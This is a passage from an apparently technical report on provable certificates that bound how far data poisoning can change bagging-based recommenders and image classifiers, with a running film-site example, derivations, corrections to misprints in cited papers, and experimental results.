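The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If training is deterministic, the subsamples whose base models choose B form such an event, so an attack cannot change B's selection probability by more than the distance between the subsample's distributions before and after the attack. The same bound holds if training is random, because B's selection probability is then an average of the probabilities of such events. When the attacker replaces examples, the distance is at most Δ.

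In differential privacy, Balle and colleagues find that the same distance, which they write as η, determines how much privacy subsampling adds. Suppose that changing one person's record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. If the algorithm runs on a random subsample instead, the factor drops to

1 + η(e^ε − 1)

With η = 0.05, as for one replaced user in the running example, a factor of 2.72 drops to 1.09. This result holds only if the learning algorithm is already private. The poisoning certificates apply to any algorithm, including those with no finite ε, so they can use only the additive bound p ± Δ.

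Rose and Oprea place pure subsampling within a broader framework that uses hockey-stick divergences. For a number β ≥ 0, let S(β) be the sum of the positive values of p′ − βp over all subsamples, where p and p′ are a subsample's probabilities before and after the attack. The hockey-stick divergence is S(β) when β ≥ 1 and S(β) − (1 − β) when β < 1. At β = 1, it equals the total variation distance.

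Each β gives an upper bound on the new selection probability:

p′ ≤ βp + S(β)

For some defences, the best certificate requires divergences at values of β other than 1. Replacement with pure subsampling is simpler. Suppose every record is different. Unchanged subsamples have total probability 1 − Δ both before and after the attack, so they contribute (1 − β)(1 − Δ) to S(β) when β is below 1, and nothing otherwise. Subsamples with a new example contribute Δ. The hockey-stick divergence is therefore

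Δ · min(1, β)

The total variation distance alone determines the whole curve. Setting β = 1 gives the bound p + Δ. Larger values give βp + Δ, which is no better. Smaller values give 1 − β(1 − p − Δ), which improves on p + Δ only if p + Δ exceeds 1, and then β = 0 gives the best bound, 1. The full curve therefore improves on the direct count only by capping the bound at 1. It becomes useful when the defender also adds noise to the training data, because it is then no longer possible to tell for certain from a subsample whether it contains a changed example.

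The exact result depends on what Rose and Oprea call record-distinctness, which means that no two records are the same, whether clean or the attacker's. Without this condition, Δ is still a valid bound but can be far too large. Suppose each of 1,000 records is a single yes or no, with 500 of each, and the attacker turns one no into a yes. A model trained on 50 of these records depends only on how many are yes, and the attacker's change barely affects the distribution of that count. The total variation distance is then about 0.006, although Δ is 0.05. Records containing ratings of hundreds of films are rarely identical, so the condition is reasonable for the film site.

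### A general formula for subsampling

Chen and colleagues extend the argument to any method of random selection that meets one condition. In its simplest form, the condition is that the attack multiplies the probability of every unchanged subsample by the same factor π. Let H be the probability that a subsample of the clean data contains an example the attacker removes, and H′ the probability that a subsample of the poisoned data contains a new example. Their proof then gives, for any candidate,

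π(p − H) ≤ p′ ≤ πp + H′

with cut-offs at 0 and 1. All the earlier bounds are special cases. Replacement has π = 1 and H = H′ = Δ. Insertion has π = t, H = 0 and H′ = 1 − t. Deletion has π = 1/(1 − Δ), H = Δ and H′ = 0. The formula also covers attacks that mix these operations.

The factor π depends on the way of drawing:

| Way of drawing | π |
|---|---|
| Without repeats | C(n, s) / C(n′, s) |
| With repeats | (n/n′)^s |
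| Each example independently | (1 − s/n)^(n′ − n) |

For sampling without replacement, the paper's Corollary 1 gives the factor as C(n′, s)/C(n, s), which appears to be inverted by mistake. An unchanged subsample has probability 1/C(n, s) before the attack and 1/C(n′, s) after it, so the factor must be C(n, s)/C(n′, s). The inversion arises because the appendix gives these probabilities as C(n, s) and C(n′, s) instead of their reciprocals.

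The factor matters because it determines the lead that a winning label needs over the runner-up, which is H + H′/π. If c of the original examples remain, the corrected value for draws without repeats is

1 + C(n′, s)/C(n, s) − 2C(c, s)/C(n, s)

This has the same form as the paper's result for draws with repeats, 1 + (n′/n)^s − 2(c/n)^s.

The error has no effect for replacement, where n′ equals n. For insertion, the required lead is (1 − t)/t, but the printed ratio gives t(1 − t), which is too small. With three fake users in the running example, the correct value is 0.166 and the printed one is 0.122. The gap grows with the number of fake users. Under the printed formula, a lead of 0.25 would be safe against any number of them, because t(1 − t) never exceeds 0.25. But B leads C by exactly 0.25, and ten fake users can lower B to 0.210 and raise C to 0.460.

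The paper's comparison of drawing methods still holds after the correction, because it concerns attackers who may insert, delete and replace examples. When Δ is below one half, the worst such attack consists only of replacements, and once Δ reaches one half, no lead is large enough. Separately, the paper sets H′ to 1 for attackers who only delete, but it should be 0 because deletion adds no new examples.

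Chen and colleagues also describe their certificate for bagging as tighter than the earlier one by Jia, Cao and Gong. The two certificates differ only in the rounding terms. For sampling with repeats, with n = 1000 and s = 50, each of these terms is below 10^−150, so the improvement has no practical value.

A more useful idea in the paper is to treat examples known to be clean separately. The defender draws subsamples only from the examples an attacker could have changed, and adds all the clean ones to every subsample. The bounds still hold if n counts only the exposed examples. Suppose the film site has verified 200 of its 1,000 users. If it draws 40 of the other 800, three replaced users give a hit probability of 0.143, as before, but each base model learns from 240 users instead of 50. In the experiments, a larger clean set raised the share of correctly certified images at every attack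 size, most of all when the subsamples were small.

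## When one candidate provably stays ahead of another

Suppose that B leads C on the clean data and the attacker replaces m training examples. B keeps at least its clean selection probability minus Δ, and C reaches at most its own plus Δ. If B's lowest value is above C's highest, C cannot overtake B. With g for the gap between the two clean selection probabilities, the condition is

g > 2Δ

The 2 appears because moving a vote from B to C narrows the gap by two, since B loses a vote and C gains one. The condition holds for any b because the bounds on a single candidate do not depend on b.

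B leads C by 0.25, so Δ must stay below 0.125. Two replaced users give 2Δ = 0.195 and three give 0.286, so B provably stays ahead of C for up to two replacements. This largest safe m is the certified number of changes, which Jia and colleagues, in their paper on bagging, call the certified poisoning size. It differs from pair to pair:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays ahead of | 3 | 4 | 4 |
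| B stays ahead of | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Both films therefore stay on the list for m up to 2. An operator who wants to protect the whole list needs to compare only the last candidate on it with the first one off it, because the gap between any other listed and unlisted candidate is at least as large.

The order of A and B is more fragile. A leads by 0.10, and replacing one user makes 2Δ exactly 0.10, which allows a tie. If the site drew with repeats, 2Δ would be 0.098, and A would provably stay in first place after one user was replaced.

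### Solving for the number of changes

For drawing with repeats, Jia and colleagues solve the condition for m to get a closed formula for each kind of attack. The table omits their rounding terms, which are below 10^−150 in the running example.

| Attack | Gap needed for m changes | Safe for every m below | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing | 2(1 − (1 − m/n)^s) | n(1 − (1 − g/2)^(1/s)) | 2.67, so 2 |
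| Inserting | (1 + m/n)^s − 1 | n((1 + g)^(1/s) − 1) | 4.47, so 4 |
| Deleting | 1 − (1 − m/n)^s | n(1 − (1 − g)^(1/s)) | 5.74, so 5 |

Drawing without repeats gives the same whole numbers here.

Since Δ is close to ms/n for small attacks, the certified number of replacements is roughly

m ≈ ng/(2s)

For B against C this gives 2.5. The approximation is safe because Δ never exceeds ms/n. For deletions, the figure is ng/s, which is also safe. For insertions, ng/s is slightly too high, because five fake users require a gap of 0.283, not 0.25.

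The certified share of the training data, m/n, depends on g and s but hardly on n. With the same g and s, a site with twice as many users can tolerate about twice as many replacements. Even when the vote is unanimous (g = 1), Δ must be below one half, which limits m to about 0.69n/s. In the running example, the limit is 13 users out of 1,000.

### Why deletion is the mildest attack

An attack destroys the subsamples that contain a removed example and creates subsamples that contain a new one. All the others vote as before. In the worst case, every destroyed subsample voted for B and every created one votes for C, so C cannot overtake B if B's lead, counted in subsamples, exceeds the number destroyed plus the number created. The total number of subsamples may change, but that does not affect which film has more votes.

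Deletion only destroys subsamples and insertion only creates them. Replacement does both, so it requires about twice the lead.

Deleting users changes fewer subsamples than inserting the same number. Each deletion destroys fewer subsamples than the one before, because some of the deleted user's subsamples are already gone. Each insertion creates more subsamples than the one before, because the new user can also appear with earlier fake users. Five deletions remove 22.7% of the original number of subsamples, while five insertions add 29.1%. B's lead of 25% therefore survives five deletions but may not survive five insertions.

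The difference is largest when the vote is unanimous. If every base model votes for B, deletions cannot change the result, because the remaining subsamples all produce votes for B, but fourteen insertions or fourteen replacements might change it.

Jia and colleagues also cover attackers who mix the three operations and so choose the new size n′ of the training set. An attack of size m leaves c = max(n, n′) − m of the original examples. With repeats, the condition is

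1 + (n′/n)^s − 2(c/n)^s < g

for every n′ from n − m to n + m. The left side is the number of subsamples destroyed and created, divided by the original number.

An attacker gains nothing by making the training set smaller than n. The attack removes m original examples either way, and inserting fewer new ones only creates fewer subsamples. Making the training set larger than n creates more subsamples but leaves more original examples in place. Jia and colleagues show that n′ = n is the attacker's best choice as long as m is at most n(1 − 2^(−1/(s−1))), which is about 14 in the running example. For any larger m, 2Δ exceeds 1, so no lead is large enough. The formula for replacement therefore also gives the certified number for arbitrary mixtures, which is why the two guarantees coincided in their experiments.

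### What "tight" means

Jia and colleagues prove that their certified number is tight. For every m above it, there is a learning algorithm that fits the known vote shares and under which some attack with m changes makes the leader lose or tie.

For B against C, three replacements should therefore be enough. To construct the learning algorithm, pick three users for the attacker to replace and fix the vote of every possible subsample as follows:

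| Contents of the subsample | Share before | Share after | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three users | 0.143 | 0 | all for B |
| Only unchanged users | 0.857 | 0.857 | A 0.450, B 0.207, C 0.100, D 0.060, E 0.040 |
| At least one fake user | 0 | 0.143 | all for C |

Before the attack, this algorithm produces exactly the vote shares of the running example. Afterwards, A still has 0.45, but B has 0.207 and C has 0.243, so C replaces B on the list. The nearest-neighbour recommender in the previous section can behave this way, so the construction does not require an absurd algorithm.

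The theorem has three conditions. First, the leader's and runner-up's assumed probabilities must add up to at most 1. Second, it must be possible to divide the remaining votes among the other candidates without any of them exceeding the runner-up, so with L candidates, the leader's probability plus L − 1 times the runner-up's must be at least 1. Third, the rounding terms must be zero.

Exact probabilities always meet the first two conditions, but estimates may not. Suppose a defender knows only that the leader among five candidates has a probability of at least 0.40 and that no other candidate has more than 0.10. The other four have at most 0.40 together, so the leader has at least 0.60. The defender can therefore certify with a gap of 0.50 instead of 0.30.

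"Tight" means that no one can prove a larger number from the vote shares alone, without assumptions about the learning algorithm. A particular recommender may still withstand three replacements. For example, suppose each base model ignores its training data and names A with probability 0.45, B with probability 0.35, and so on. The vote shares are the same as in the running example and no attack can change them, yet the certified number for B against C is still 2.

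Rose and Oprea reach the same threshold using hockey-stick divergences. They show that when an attacker replaces examples, a defender who knows only the top two vote shares can certify the winner if and only if the gap exceeds 2Δ, whether the system samples with or without replacement. The "only if" direction assumes that all records are distinct.

### Experiments on images

Jia and colleagues presented experiments at the AAAI conference in 2021 that measured certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the winning label is correct and provably survives m changes.

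The 91.1% result on MNIST was for 100 changes to the training set, with 100 images per subsample. The hit probability is 0.154, so the correct label needed a lead of about 307 votes out of 1,000, plus an allowance for the error in estimating the vote shares.

The 96.95% result on the digits 1 and 7 was for 50 changes among 13,007 training images, with 50 images per subsample. The required lead was therefore 0.35, so with only two labels, the winner needed at least 67.5% of the vote.

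The two earlier methods certified nothing at 50 changes because their guarantees suit much smaller attacks. With the differentially private classifier's ε of 0.3, one changed image can alter the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 1.35, apart from a small additive term, but 50 changes can alter it by a factor of e^15, more than three million. The other method, random flipping, certifies a number of changed pixels and labels. A poisoned image can change 784 pixels and one label, so certifying 50 images requires a guarantee against 39,250 changed values. Both methods also train every model on the full training set, which made them too slow for Jia and colleagues to test on all ten digits.

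The choice of s has a large effect on these guarantees. The table applies the formula for replacement to the full MNIST training set.

| Images per subsample, s | Lead needed for 100 changes | Most changes any vote can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 1,370 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 826 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 414 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 207 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 103 |

Doubling the subsample size s nearly doubles the required lead for small attacks. A larger subsample therefore helps only if it makes the base models agree much more often. This is easier on simple tasks, where a few dozen examples already give a usable model.

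CIFAR-10 is harder. It contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Jia and colleagues used 500 images per subsample by default, so even a unanimous vote could certify at most 69 changes, or 0.14% of the training set. They obtained much better certificates with a network pretrained on ImageNet. The network converted each photograph into a list of features, and each base model trained on the features of only 100 photographs. This raised the limit to 345 changes, but the guarantee then assumes that nobody poisoned the pretrained network.

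Rose and Oprea measured bagging again in 2026, training all networks from scratch. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 base models and 200 photographs per subsample, bagging had a certified accuracy of 14.7% when the attacker could replace 0.05% of the training set, or 25 photographs. Guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time. The required lead was only 0.19, but networks trained on only 200 photographs rarely agree on the correct class.

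They also tested whether adding random noise to the training images and labels improves on plain bagging when the attacker can change each image only slightly. Noise in the labels helped only on tasks with two classes. On the digits 1 and 7, with 30 images per subsample, the noisy version certified some predictions against changes to 3.5% of the training set. Without noise, no vote could certify a prediction against changes to more than 2.3% of the set.

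Adding noise to the images helped on all ten digits, but only against small changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the guarantee was much stronger than plain bagging's when the attacker could move each image by a Euclidean distance of 1. At a distance of 2, it was almost the same as plain bagging's, which holds against unlimited changes.

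## Joint bounds when candidates compete for the same votes

Separate intervals for each candidate allow for attacks that nobody could carry out. If an attacker replaces five users in the running example, the separate upper bounds are 0.327 for C, 0.287 for D and 0.267 for E, which add up to about 0.88. But the three films start with 0.20 between them and the attacker controls 0.227 of the votes, so their total cannot exceed 0.427. Each film can reach its own upper bound only if the other two gain nothing.

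This matters for lists because an attacker who wants to displace several films must move several outsiders onto the list at once. The main theorem of PORE, by Jia and colleagues, uses the limit on the outsiders' combined votes to calculate how many members of a set G provably stay on the list (the certified intersection size). It applies when the attacker inserts m fake users with any ratings, and it works for any list length k and any number b of candidates per base model.

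### What the attacker has to achieve

Suppose G has d members and the attacker wants fewer than v of them on the list. If the list has ten places and v = 4, at most three members of G may remain, so outsiders must fill at least seven places. In general, outsiders must fill at least k − v + 1 places, and at least d − v + 1 members of G must be missing from the list.

The attack can succeed only if the weakest outsider on the list has at least as many votes as the strongest missing member. The proof sets a lower limit on the votes of the strongest missing member and an upper limit on those of the weakest outsider. If the lower limit is above the upper one, the attack is impossible and at least v members stay on the list.

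The calculation uses these quantities, all for one subscriber:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p_v | Clean selection probability of the v-th strongest member of G |
| r | k − v + 1, the number of outsiders that must get onto the list |
| q_1 ≥ … ≥ q_r | Clean selection probabilities of the r strongest outsiders |
| Q_c | Sum of the c smallest of these, q_(r−c+1) + … + q_r |
| t | C(n, s)/C(n + m, s), the share of subsamples without fake users after the attack |
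| σ | s/(t(n + m)) − s/n, the margin that the fake users make necessary |

A defender who has only estimates uses lower bounds for the members of G and upper bounds for the outsiders.

### Limits for members and outsiders

At most v − 1 members remain on the list, so at least one of the v strongest is missing. When users are inserted, every candidate keeps at least a fraction t of its clean votes. The strongest missing member therefore has a selection probability of at least t·p_v.

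Considering several members jointly would not raise this limit. If every base model trained on a fake user's ratings votes for outsiders, all members of G fall to their lower bounds at the same time. Their average is then t times their clean average, which never exceeds the value for the strongest member.

For the outsiders, start with a bound on one candidate. Whichever r outsiders get in, at least one of them ranks r-th or lower among the outsiders on the clean data. It keeps t times its clean votes. The attacker controls a further share s/(n + m) − t·s/n, as derived earlier, which equals tσ. The weakest outsider on the list therefore has at most

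t(q_r + σ)

The shared bound uses the fact that each base model has only b votes. The base models that the attacker influences can add at most b·tσ to all outsiders combined. The attacker does best by promoting the r strongest outsiders. Together, the c weakest of these can reach at most t(Q_c + bσ), and the weakest of a group cannot exceed the group's average. This gives another upper limit:

t(Q_c + bσ)/c

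When b = 1, an attacker who wants to raise the lowest vote count among several outsiders would give votes to the weakest until it ties with the next weakest, then raise both together, and so on. The best value of c is the number of outsiders that receive votes this way. A film that already has plenty of votes would receive none from the attacker, and including it in the average would only weaken the bound.

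### One lemma for several candidates

Jia and colleagues derive the shared bound from a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma for several functions. For c outsiders, let g_j(Z) be the probability that a base model trained on subsample Z votes for outsider j. These probabilities add up to at most b for every Z, so their sum divided by b lies between 0 and 1:

h(Z) = (g_1(Z) + … + g_c(Z))/b

The function h therefore behaves like the vote for a single candidate, and the original lemma applies to it.

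To see why, let W be a set of subsamples whose likelihood ratios are at least μ, while all other subsamples have ratios of at most μ. Suppose that W was at least as probable before the attack as the average of h. After the attack, the average of h minus the probability of W equals

(sum of h outside W) − (sum of 1 − h inside W)

where each sum weights the subsamples by their probabilities after the attack. Outside W, these probabilities are at most μ times the old ones. Inside W, they are at least μ times the old ones. Since neither h nor 1 − h is negative, the difference is at most μ times the same difference before the attack, which was zero or less. So the average of h cannot exceed the probability of W after the attack either.

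For inserted users, W consists of every subsample that contains the subscriber and a fake user, plus clean subsamples with total probability Q_c/b before the attack. After the attack, W has probability t(Q_c/b + σ). Multiplying this by b gives the shared bound. PORE's version of the lemma also sets aside the subsamples without the subscriber, because their base models recommend nothing to that subscriber.

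Direct counting gives the same result here, since the clean subsamples all keep the same relative weight and the new ones have at most b votes each. The lemma is needed when an attack changes the probabilities of different samples by different factors, as happens when a defence adds random noise.

### The inequality and the search for v

Both limits contain the factor t, which cancels. At least v members of G provably stay on the list if

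p_v > min( q_r + σ, (Q_1 + bσ)/1, (Q_2 + bσ)/2, …, (Q_r + bσ)/r )

The certified intersection size is the largest v from 1 to min(d, k) that satisfies this condition, or 0 if none does. The inequality omits PORE's rounding terms, which are again negligible.

Sharing can improve the bound only when c is greater than b. If ten outsiders must rise and each base model names one film, the attacker has to spread the new votes over all ten. If each base model names ten films, every influenced model can vote for all ten outsiders, and the shared bound gives no advantage. For a given b, the benefit is greatest when v is small, because r is then large.

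In the running example, every base model votes regardless of who is in its subsample, so σ is (1 − t)/t. If G is the clean list (A and B) and v = 1, then r is 2 and the attacker must lift two outsiders above A. The strongest pair is C and D. The table gives selection probabilities divided by t, so A stays at 0.45.

| Fake users | σ | D alone, at most | Weaker of C and D, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
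| 6 | 0.359 | 0.419 | 0.259 |
| 7 | 0.430 | 0.490 | 0.295 |
| 10 | 0.665 | 0.725 | 0.413 |
| 11 | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.456 |

The separate interval for D guarantees that at least one of A and B stays in the top k against up to six fake users. The shared bound raises that number to ten. With eleven, the attacker can lift C and D to 0.456 each, just above A.

The PORE algorithm finds v by binary search, rounding each midpoint up. As v increases, p_v never rises, and the right-hand side never falls because fewer outsiders share the votes. If the condition holds for one v, it therefore holds for every smaller one. The algorithm then checks the value that remains, since even v = 1 may fail.

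### A film site with 943 users

One of the PORE datasets has 943 users, and the default subsample size for it is 200. The margins are then:

- one fake user: σ = 0.057
- two fake users: σ = 0.129
- three fake users: σ = 0.219

The subscriber is in only 200/943, or 21.2%, of the subsamples, so no film can have a selection probability above 0.212. With three fake users, the margin already exceeds that limit.

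This ceiling makes the numbers look worse than they are. Divide every selection probability by s/n to obtain the film's share of the base models that include the subscriber. The shares range from 0 to 1 and add up to b, as in the running example. The margin becomes

σn/s = C(n + m − 1, s − 1)/C(n − 1, s − 1) − 1

This is the margin for a site that always includes the subscriber and draws the other 199 users from the remaining 942. Both sides of the inequality change by the same factor, so the base models that cast no votes do not weaken the certificate, although they leave fewer votes for estimating the probabilities.

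Suppose, for illustration, that ten films on a subscriber's list have shares of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Thirty other films have 0.001 each. With b = 1, the numbers of listed films that provably stay are:

| Fake users | Margin σ | Margin as a share, σn/s | Films safe with separate bounds | Films safe with the shared bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.267 | 1 | 5 |
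| 2 | 0.129 | 0.606 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.219 | 1.034 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.334 | 1.576 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.480 | 2.262 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.664 | 3.129 | 0 | 0 |

For one fake user, the binary search first tries v = 6. Five outsiders would have to rise, and each could reach 0.001 + 0.267/5, or 0.054. This is more than the sixth film's 0.05, so the test fails. The search then succeeds at 3, 4 and 5. At v = 5, six outsiders must share the votes, so each can reach only 0.046, which is less than the fifth film's 0.07.

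The most favourable case is a unanimous vote for one film in G. With separate bounds, this film is safe against two fake users, because a third raises the required margin above 1. With the shared bound and a list of ten, it is safe against ten. After ten insertions, 90.5% of the base models that vote have at least one fake user in their subsamples. But the attacker needs ten other films to overtake this one, and splitting 90.5% of the votes among them gives each about 9.1%, less than the 9.5% the original film keeps. The guarantee no longer holds with eleven fake users.

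PORE has another advantage over the baseline in its experiments besides the shared bound. The baseline applies the older bagging certificate to each film separately, and Jia and colleagues credit PORE's better results to considering films jointly. But for one fake user, the bagging certificate requires a lead of at least (1 + 1/n)^s − 1, which is always more than s/n. Here that minimum is 0.236, above the ceiling of 0.212, so the older certificate, applied directly to these selection probabilities, could never protect a film against even one fake user. PORE's bound for a single candidate requires a lead of only 0.057 because it accounts for the subscriber's presence in the subsample.

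The same ceiling could improve another step in PORE. When the defender has only estimates, the outsiders' upper bounds may add up to more votes than exist, so PORE limits their total to b minus the sum of the lower bounds for the members of G. Since only a share s/n of the base models vote for the subscriber, b·s/n minus that sum would be a valid and lower limit. With 943 users and b = 1, PORE's limit is never below 0.788, although the votes for all films total only 0.212.

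### Shared losses in image classification

Inserted users cannot remove votes from the clean subsamples, so PORE has to consider only how outsiders share gains. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) also considers losses. It protects a trained classifier that assigns several labels to an image against changes to that image. Like the top-k defence based on random noise described earlier, it takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, but each copy receives b labels instead of one.

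The strength of the attack depends on z, the Euclidean length of the change divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If a label has probability p on the clean image, its probability on the altered image is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − z)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For u labels whose probabilities add up to P, the strongest has at least

(b/u)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(P/b) − z)

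The upper limits for outsiders have the same form, with a plus sign before z. As in PORE, the certificate compares the best lower limit for the true labels with the best upper limit for the false ones.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a bicycle, each label has probability 0.45, b is 1 and z is 1. The bound for a single label allows its probability to fall to 0.130. The two labels' combined probability starts at 0.90 and stays at or above 0.611, so the more probable label keeps at least 0.305. Suppressing both labels is therefore much harder than suppressing just one, which an attacker may be able to do.

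Jia and colleagues measured the effect of joint bounds on 500 photographs from VOC 2007, which has 20 kinds of object. Each noisy copy received one label, the final output had three labels, and z was 1. The joint bounds raised certified precision from 23.6% to 31.3% and certified recall from 48.8% to 66.4%. Both versions used the same classifier and noise, so the whole improvement came from a better proof.

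### Replaced users

Replacement creates poisoned subsamples and destroys clean ones, so total gains and total losses are both limited. The following extension of PORE to replacement is this report's derivation, not a published theorem.

The closest published result to this joint bound is by Jia and colleagues, for attackers who change a few pixels of an image. Their certificate for one label uses the shared gains of the labels that would have to overtake it. Because it protects only one label, there are no losses to share among protected labels. For lists of more than one label, they also showed that no certificate could cover more than one pixel beyond theirs without making assumptions about the classifier.

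For a set G, let P_u be the sum p_v + … + p_(v+u−1), where u runs from 1 to d − v + 1. Whichever d − v + 1 members go missing, the u strongest of them have at least P_u together on the clean data. Only a share Δ of the subsamples contains a replaced user. Each base model could have given this group at most min(u, b) votes, so the group loses at most min(u, b)·Δ. The strongest missing member therefore keeps at least

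(P_u − min(u, b)·Δ)/u

By the same argument, the weakest of the r outsiders on the list can have at most

(Q_c + min(c, b)·Δ)/c

At least v members stay if the largest of the lower limits, over all u, exceeds the smallest of the upper limits, over all c. Setting u = 1 and c = 1 gives the separate intervals. If only base models that include the subscriber can vote, the defender calculates shares over those base models only, and calculates Δ for s − 1 users drawn from the other n − 1. This assumes that the attacker does not replace the subscriber.

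In the running example, let G again be A and B, with v = 1. Both films must go missing, so the relevant outsiders are C and D. The limits are:

| Replaced users | Δ | A alone, at least | Stronger of A and B, at least | D alone, at most | Weaker of C and D, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.186 | 0.264 | 0.307 | 0.246 | 0.173 |
| 5 | 0.227 | 0.223 | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.193 |
| 6 | 0.265 | 0.185 | 0.267 | 0.325 | 0.213 |
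| 7 | 0.302 | 0.148 | 0.249 | 0.362 | 0.231 |
| 8 | 0.338 | 0.112 | 0.231 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

With **separate intervals**, A has at least 0.45 − Δ and D has at most 0.06 + Δ, so A stays ahead if Δ is below 0.195. This holds for four replacements but not for five.

When C and D share the gains, they have at most 0.16 + Δ together, so the weaker has at most 0.08 + Δ/2. The condition 0.45 − Δ > 0.08 + Δ/2 holds when Δ is below 0.247, which is true for five replacements but not for six.

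Accounting for shared gains and losses certifies seven replacements. A and B together keep at least 0.80 − Δ, so the stronger of them has at least 0.40 − Δ/2. The weaker of C and D has at most 0.08 + Δ/2. The stronger of A and B therefore stays ahead of the weaker of C and D if 0.40 − Δ/2 > 0.08 + Δ/2, or Δ < 0.32. Seven replacements give Δ = 0.302, and eight give Δ = 0.338.

None of this improves the guarantee that both films stay, because the attacker can break it just by lifting C above B. Only one outsider enters and one member drops out, so the attacker doesn't have to divide the changed votes among several films. The limit remains two replacements, as in the comparison of B and C above.

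### A successful attack with eight replacements

The guarantee for seven replacements is the best possible from the vote shares alone, because eight can be enough. For example, in the nearest-neighbour recommender, the five users most like the subscriber might favour A and the next three might favour B.

The attacker replaces these eight with fake users who resemble the subscriber more closely than any genuine user does. The four closest fake users favour D and the other four favour C. The votes change as follows:

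| Film | Clean votes | Lost with the eight users | Gained from fake users | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.450 | 0.227 | 0 | 0.223 |
| B | 0.350 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.239 |
| C | 0.100 | 0 | 0.152 | 0.252 |
| D | 0.060 | 0 | 0.186 | 0.246 |
| E | 0.040 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 |

The new list is C and D. The losses follow from the hit probabilities in the earlier table. A loses the 0.227 of subsamples that contain at least one of the five closest users. B loses those that contain at least one of the next three but none of the five, which is 0.338 − 0.227 = 0.111. D and C together gain the same 0.338, but their shares are divided after the fourth fake user instead of the fifth.

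The attack works because it spreads the damage almost evenly. If it took all 0.338 from A, B would stay at 0.35, safely on the list. If it gave all 0.338 to C, C would rise to 0.438, but D would stay at 0.06.

When b = 1, the joint bound for replacement is exact in this sense for any set G. The attacker can reduce the strongest missing members to a common level, which is the lower limit in the inequality, and raise the weakest outsiders to another, which is the upper limit. If the outsiders' level is higher, some learning algorithm fits the known vote shares and lets the attack succeed. The argument requires that base models can distinguish fake records from genuine ones. Rose and Oprea's condition that all records be distinct ensures this.

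The same accounting works for deletion, where the attacker destroys votes but creates none. For the guarantee that A or B stays in the running example, the three attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Certified changes with separate intervals | Certified changes with joint bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing | 4 | 7 |
| Inserting | 6 | 10 |
| Deleting | 9 | 21 |

Sharing helps most against deletion. An attacker who only deletes users cannot raise the vote counts of C and D, so they must bring both A and B below D's 0.06. This requires removing at least 0.68 of the votes, all of them for A or B.

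### Joint limits in other voting systems

Joint bounds also help when the output is a single label. In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) train each model on a fixed part of the data and choose a label in two rounds. The models first vote for their preferred labels, and then all of them choose between the two leaders. To eliminate the winner in the first round, an attacker must get two other labels ahead of it. They therefore calculate how many changes an attacker needs to put two labels ahead of a third at the same time.

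Suppose that 100 such models cast 45 votes for A, 10 for C and 6 for D, and each changed example can redirect one vote. D can overtake A after 20 changes. Getting both C and D ahead of A takes 26, because a vote moved from A to D lowers A's total but doesn't raise C's. With 25 changes, A would have 20 votes and C and D would have 41 between them, so at least one of them would have at most 20.

A different kind of joint bound considers many predictions at once. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) calculates the largest number of test predictions that one attack can change. The attacker must choose one set of base models to corrupt and use it against every test input. In each group of base models, inserting or deleting a training sample can affect one model, and modifying a sample can affect two. This kind of bound avoids the looseness, noted earlier, of certifying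 each subscriber separately as PORE does.

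## Estimating the probabilities, and results on film recommendations

The certificates so far use exact selection probabilities, which would require training a base model on every possible subsample. In practice, the defender trains T base models on random subsamples, counts their votes, and accounts for sampling error.

### From vote counts to bounds

Each base model gets its own random subsample, so it votes for a given film with the film's selection probability p, independently of the other models. The number of votes X then has a binomial distribution:

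P(X = x) = C(T, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(T − x)

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson showed in 1934 how to turn such a count into bounds on p without any approximation. For the lower bound, reduce p until a count at least as high as the observed one has only a small probability α′. For the upper bound, raise p until a count at least as low has probability α′. The results are quantiles of the Beta distribution:

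- lower bound: Beta(α′; X, T − X + 1)
- upper bound: Beta(1 − α′; X + 1, T − X)

Beta(q; x, y) is the value below which a Beta distribution with parameters x and y has probability q.

In the running example, suppose the site trains 1,000 base models and the subscriber's votes exactly match the expected counts of 350 for B and 100 for C. The site accepts a total error rate of α = 0.001 and divides it equally among the five films, so α′ is 0.0002. If B's selection probability were 0.298, the film would get 350 or more votes with probability 0.0002, so 0.298 is its lower bound. The upper bound for C is 0.138.

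B's guaranteed lead over C is therefore 0.160 instead of 0.250. A lead must exceed 0.100 to withstand one replaced user and 0.195 to withstand two, so the certificate drops from two replacements to one. More base models restore it:

| Base models T | B at least | C at most | Guaranteed lead | Certified replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.195 | 0.245 | none | none |
| 1,000 | 0.298 | 0.138 | 0.160 | 1 |
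| 10,000 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.345 | 0.103 | 0.241 | 2 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 2 |

With 100 models, the site cannot prove that B leads C even on the clean data. The intervals shrink with the square root of T, the number of models, so ten times as many models make them about three times narrower.

The formula for the upper bound in PORE has a misprint that repeats the lower bound's parameters, X and T − X + 1. The bagging paper by Jia and colleagues has the same misprint, but their earlier paper on noisy images gives the correct parameters. For a film with many votes, the misprint lowers the upper bound by only about 1/T. For a film with no votes, the printed formula effectively gives an upper bound of zero, while the correct one gives 1 − α′^(1/T).

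### Dividing the error rate among films and users

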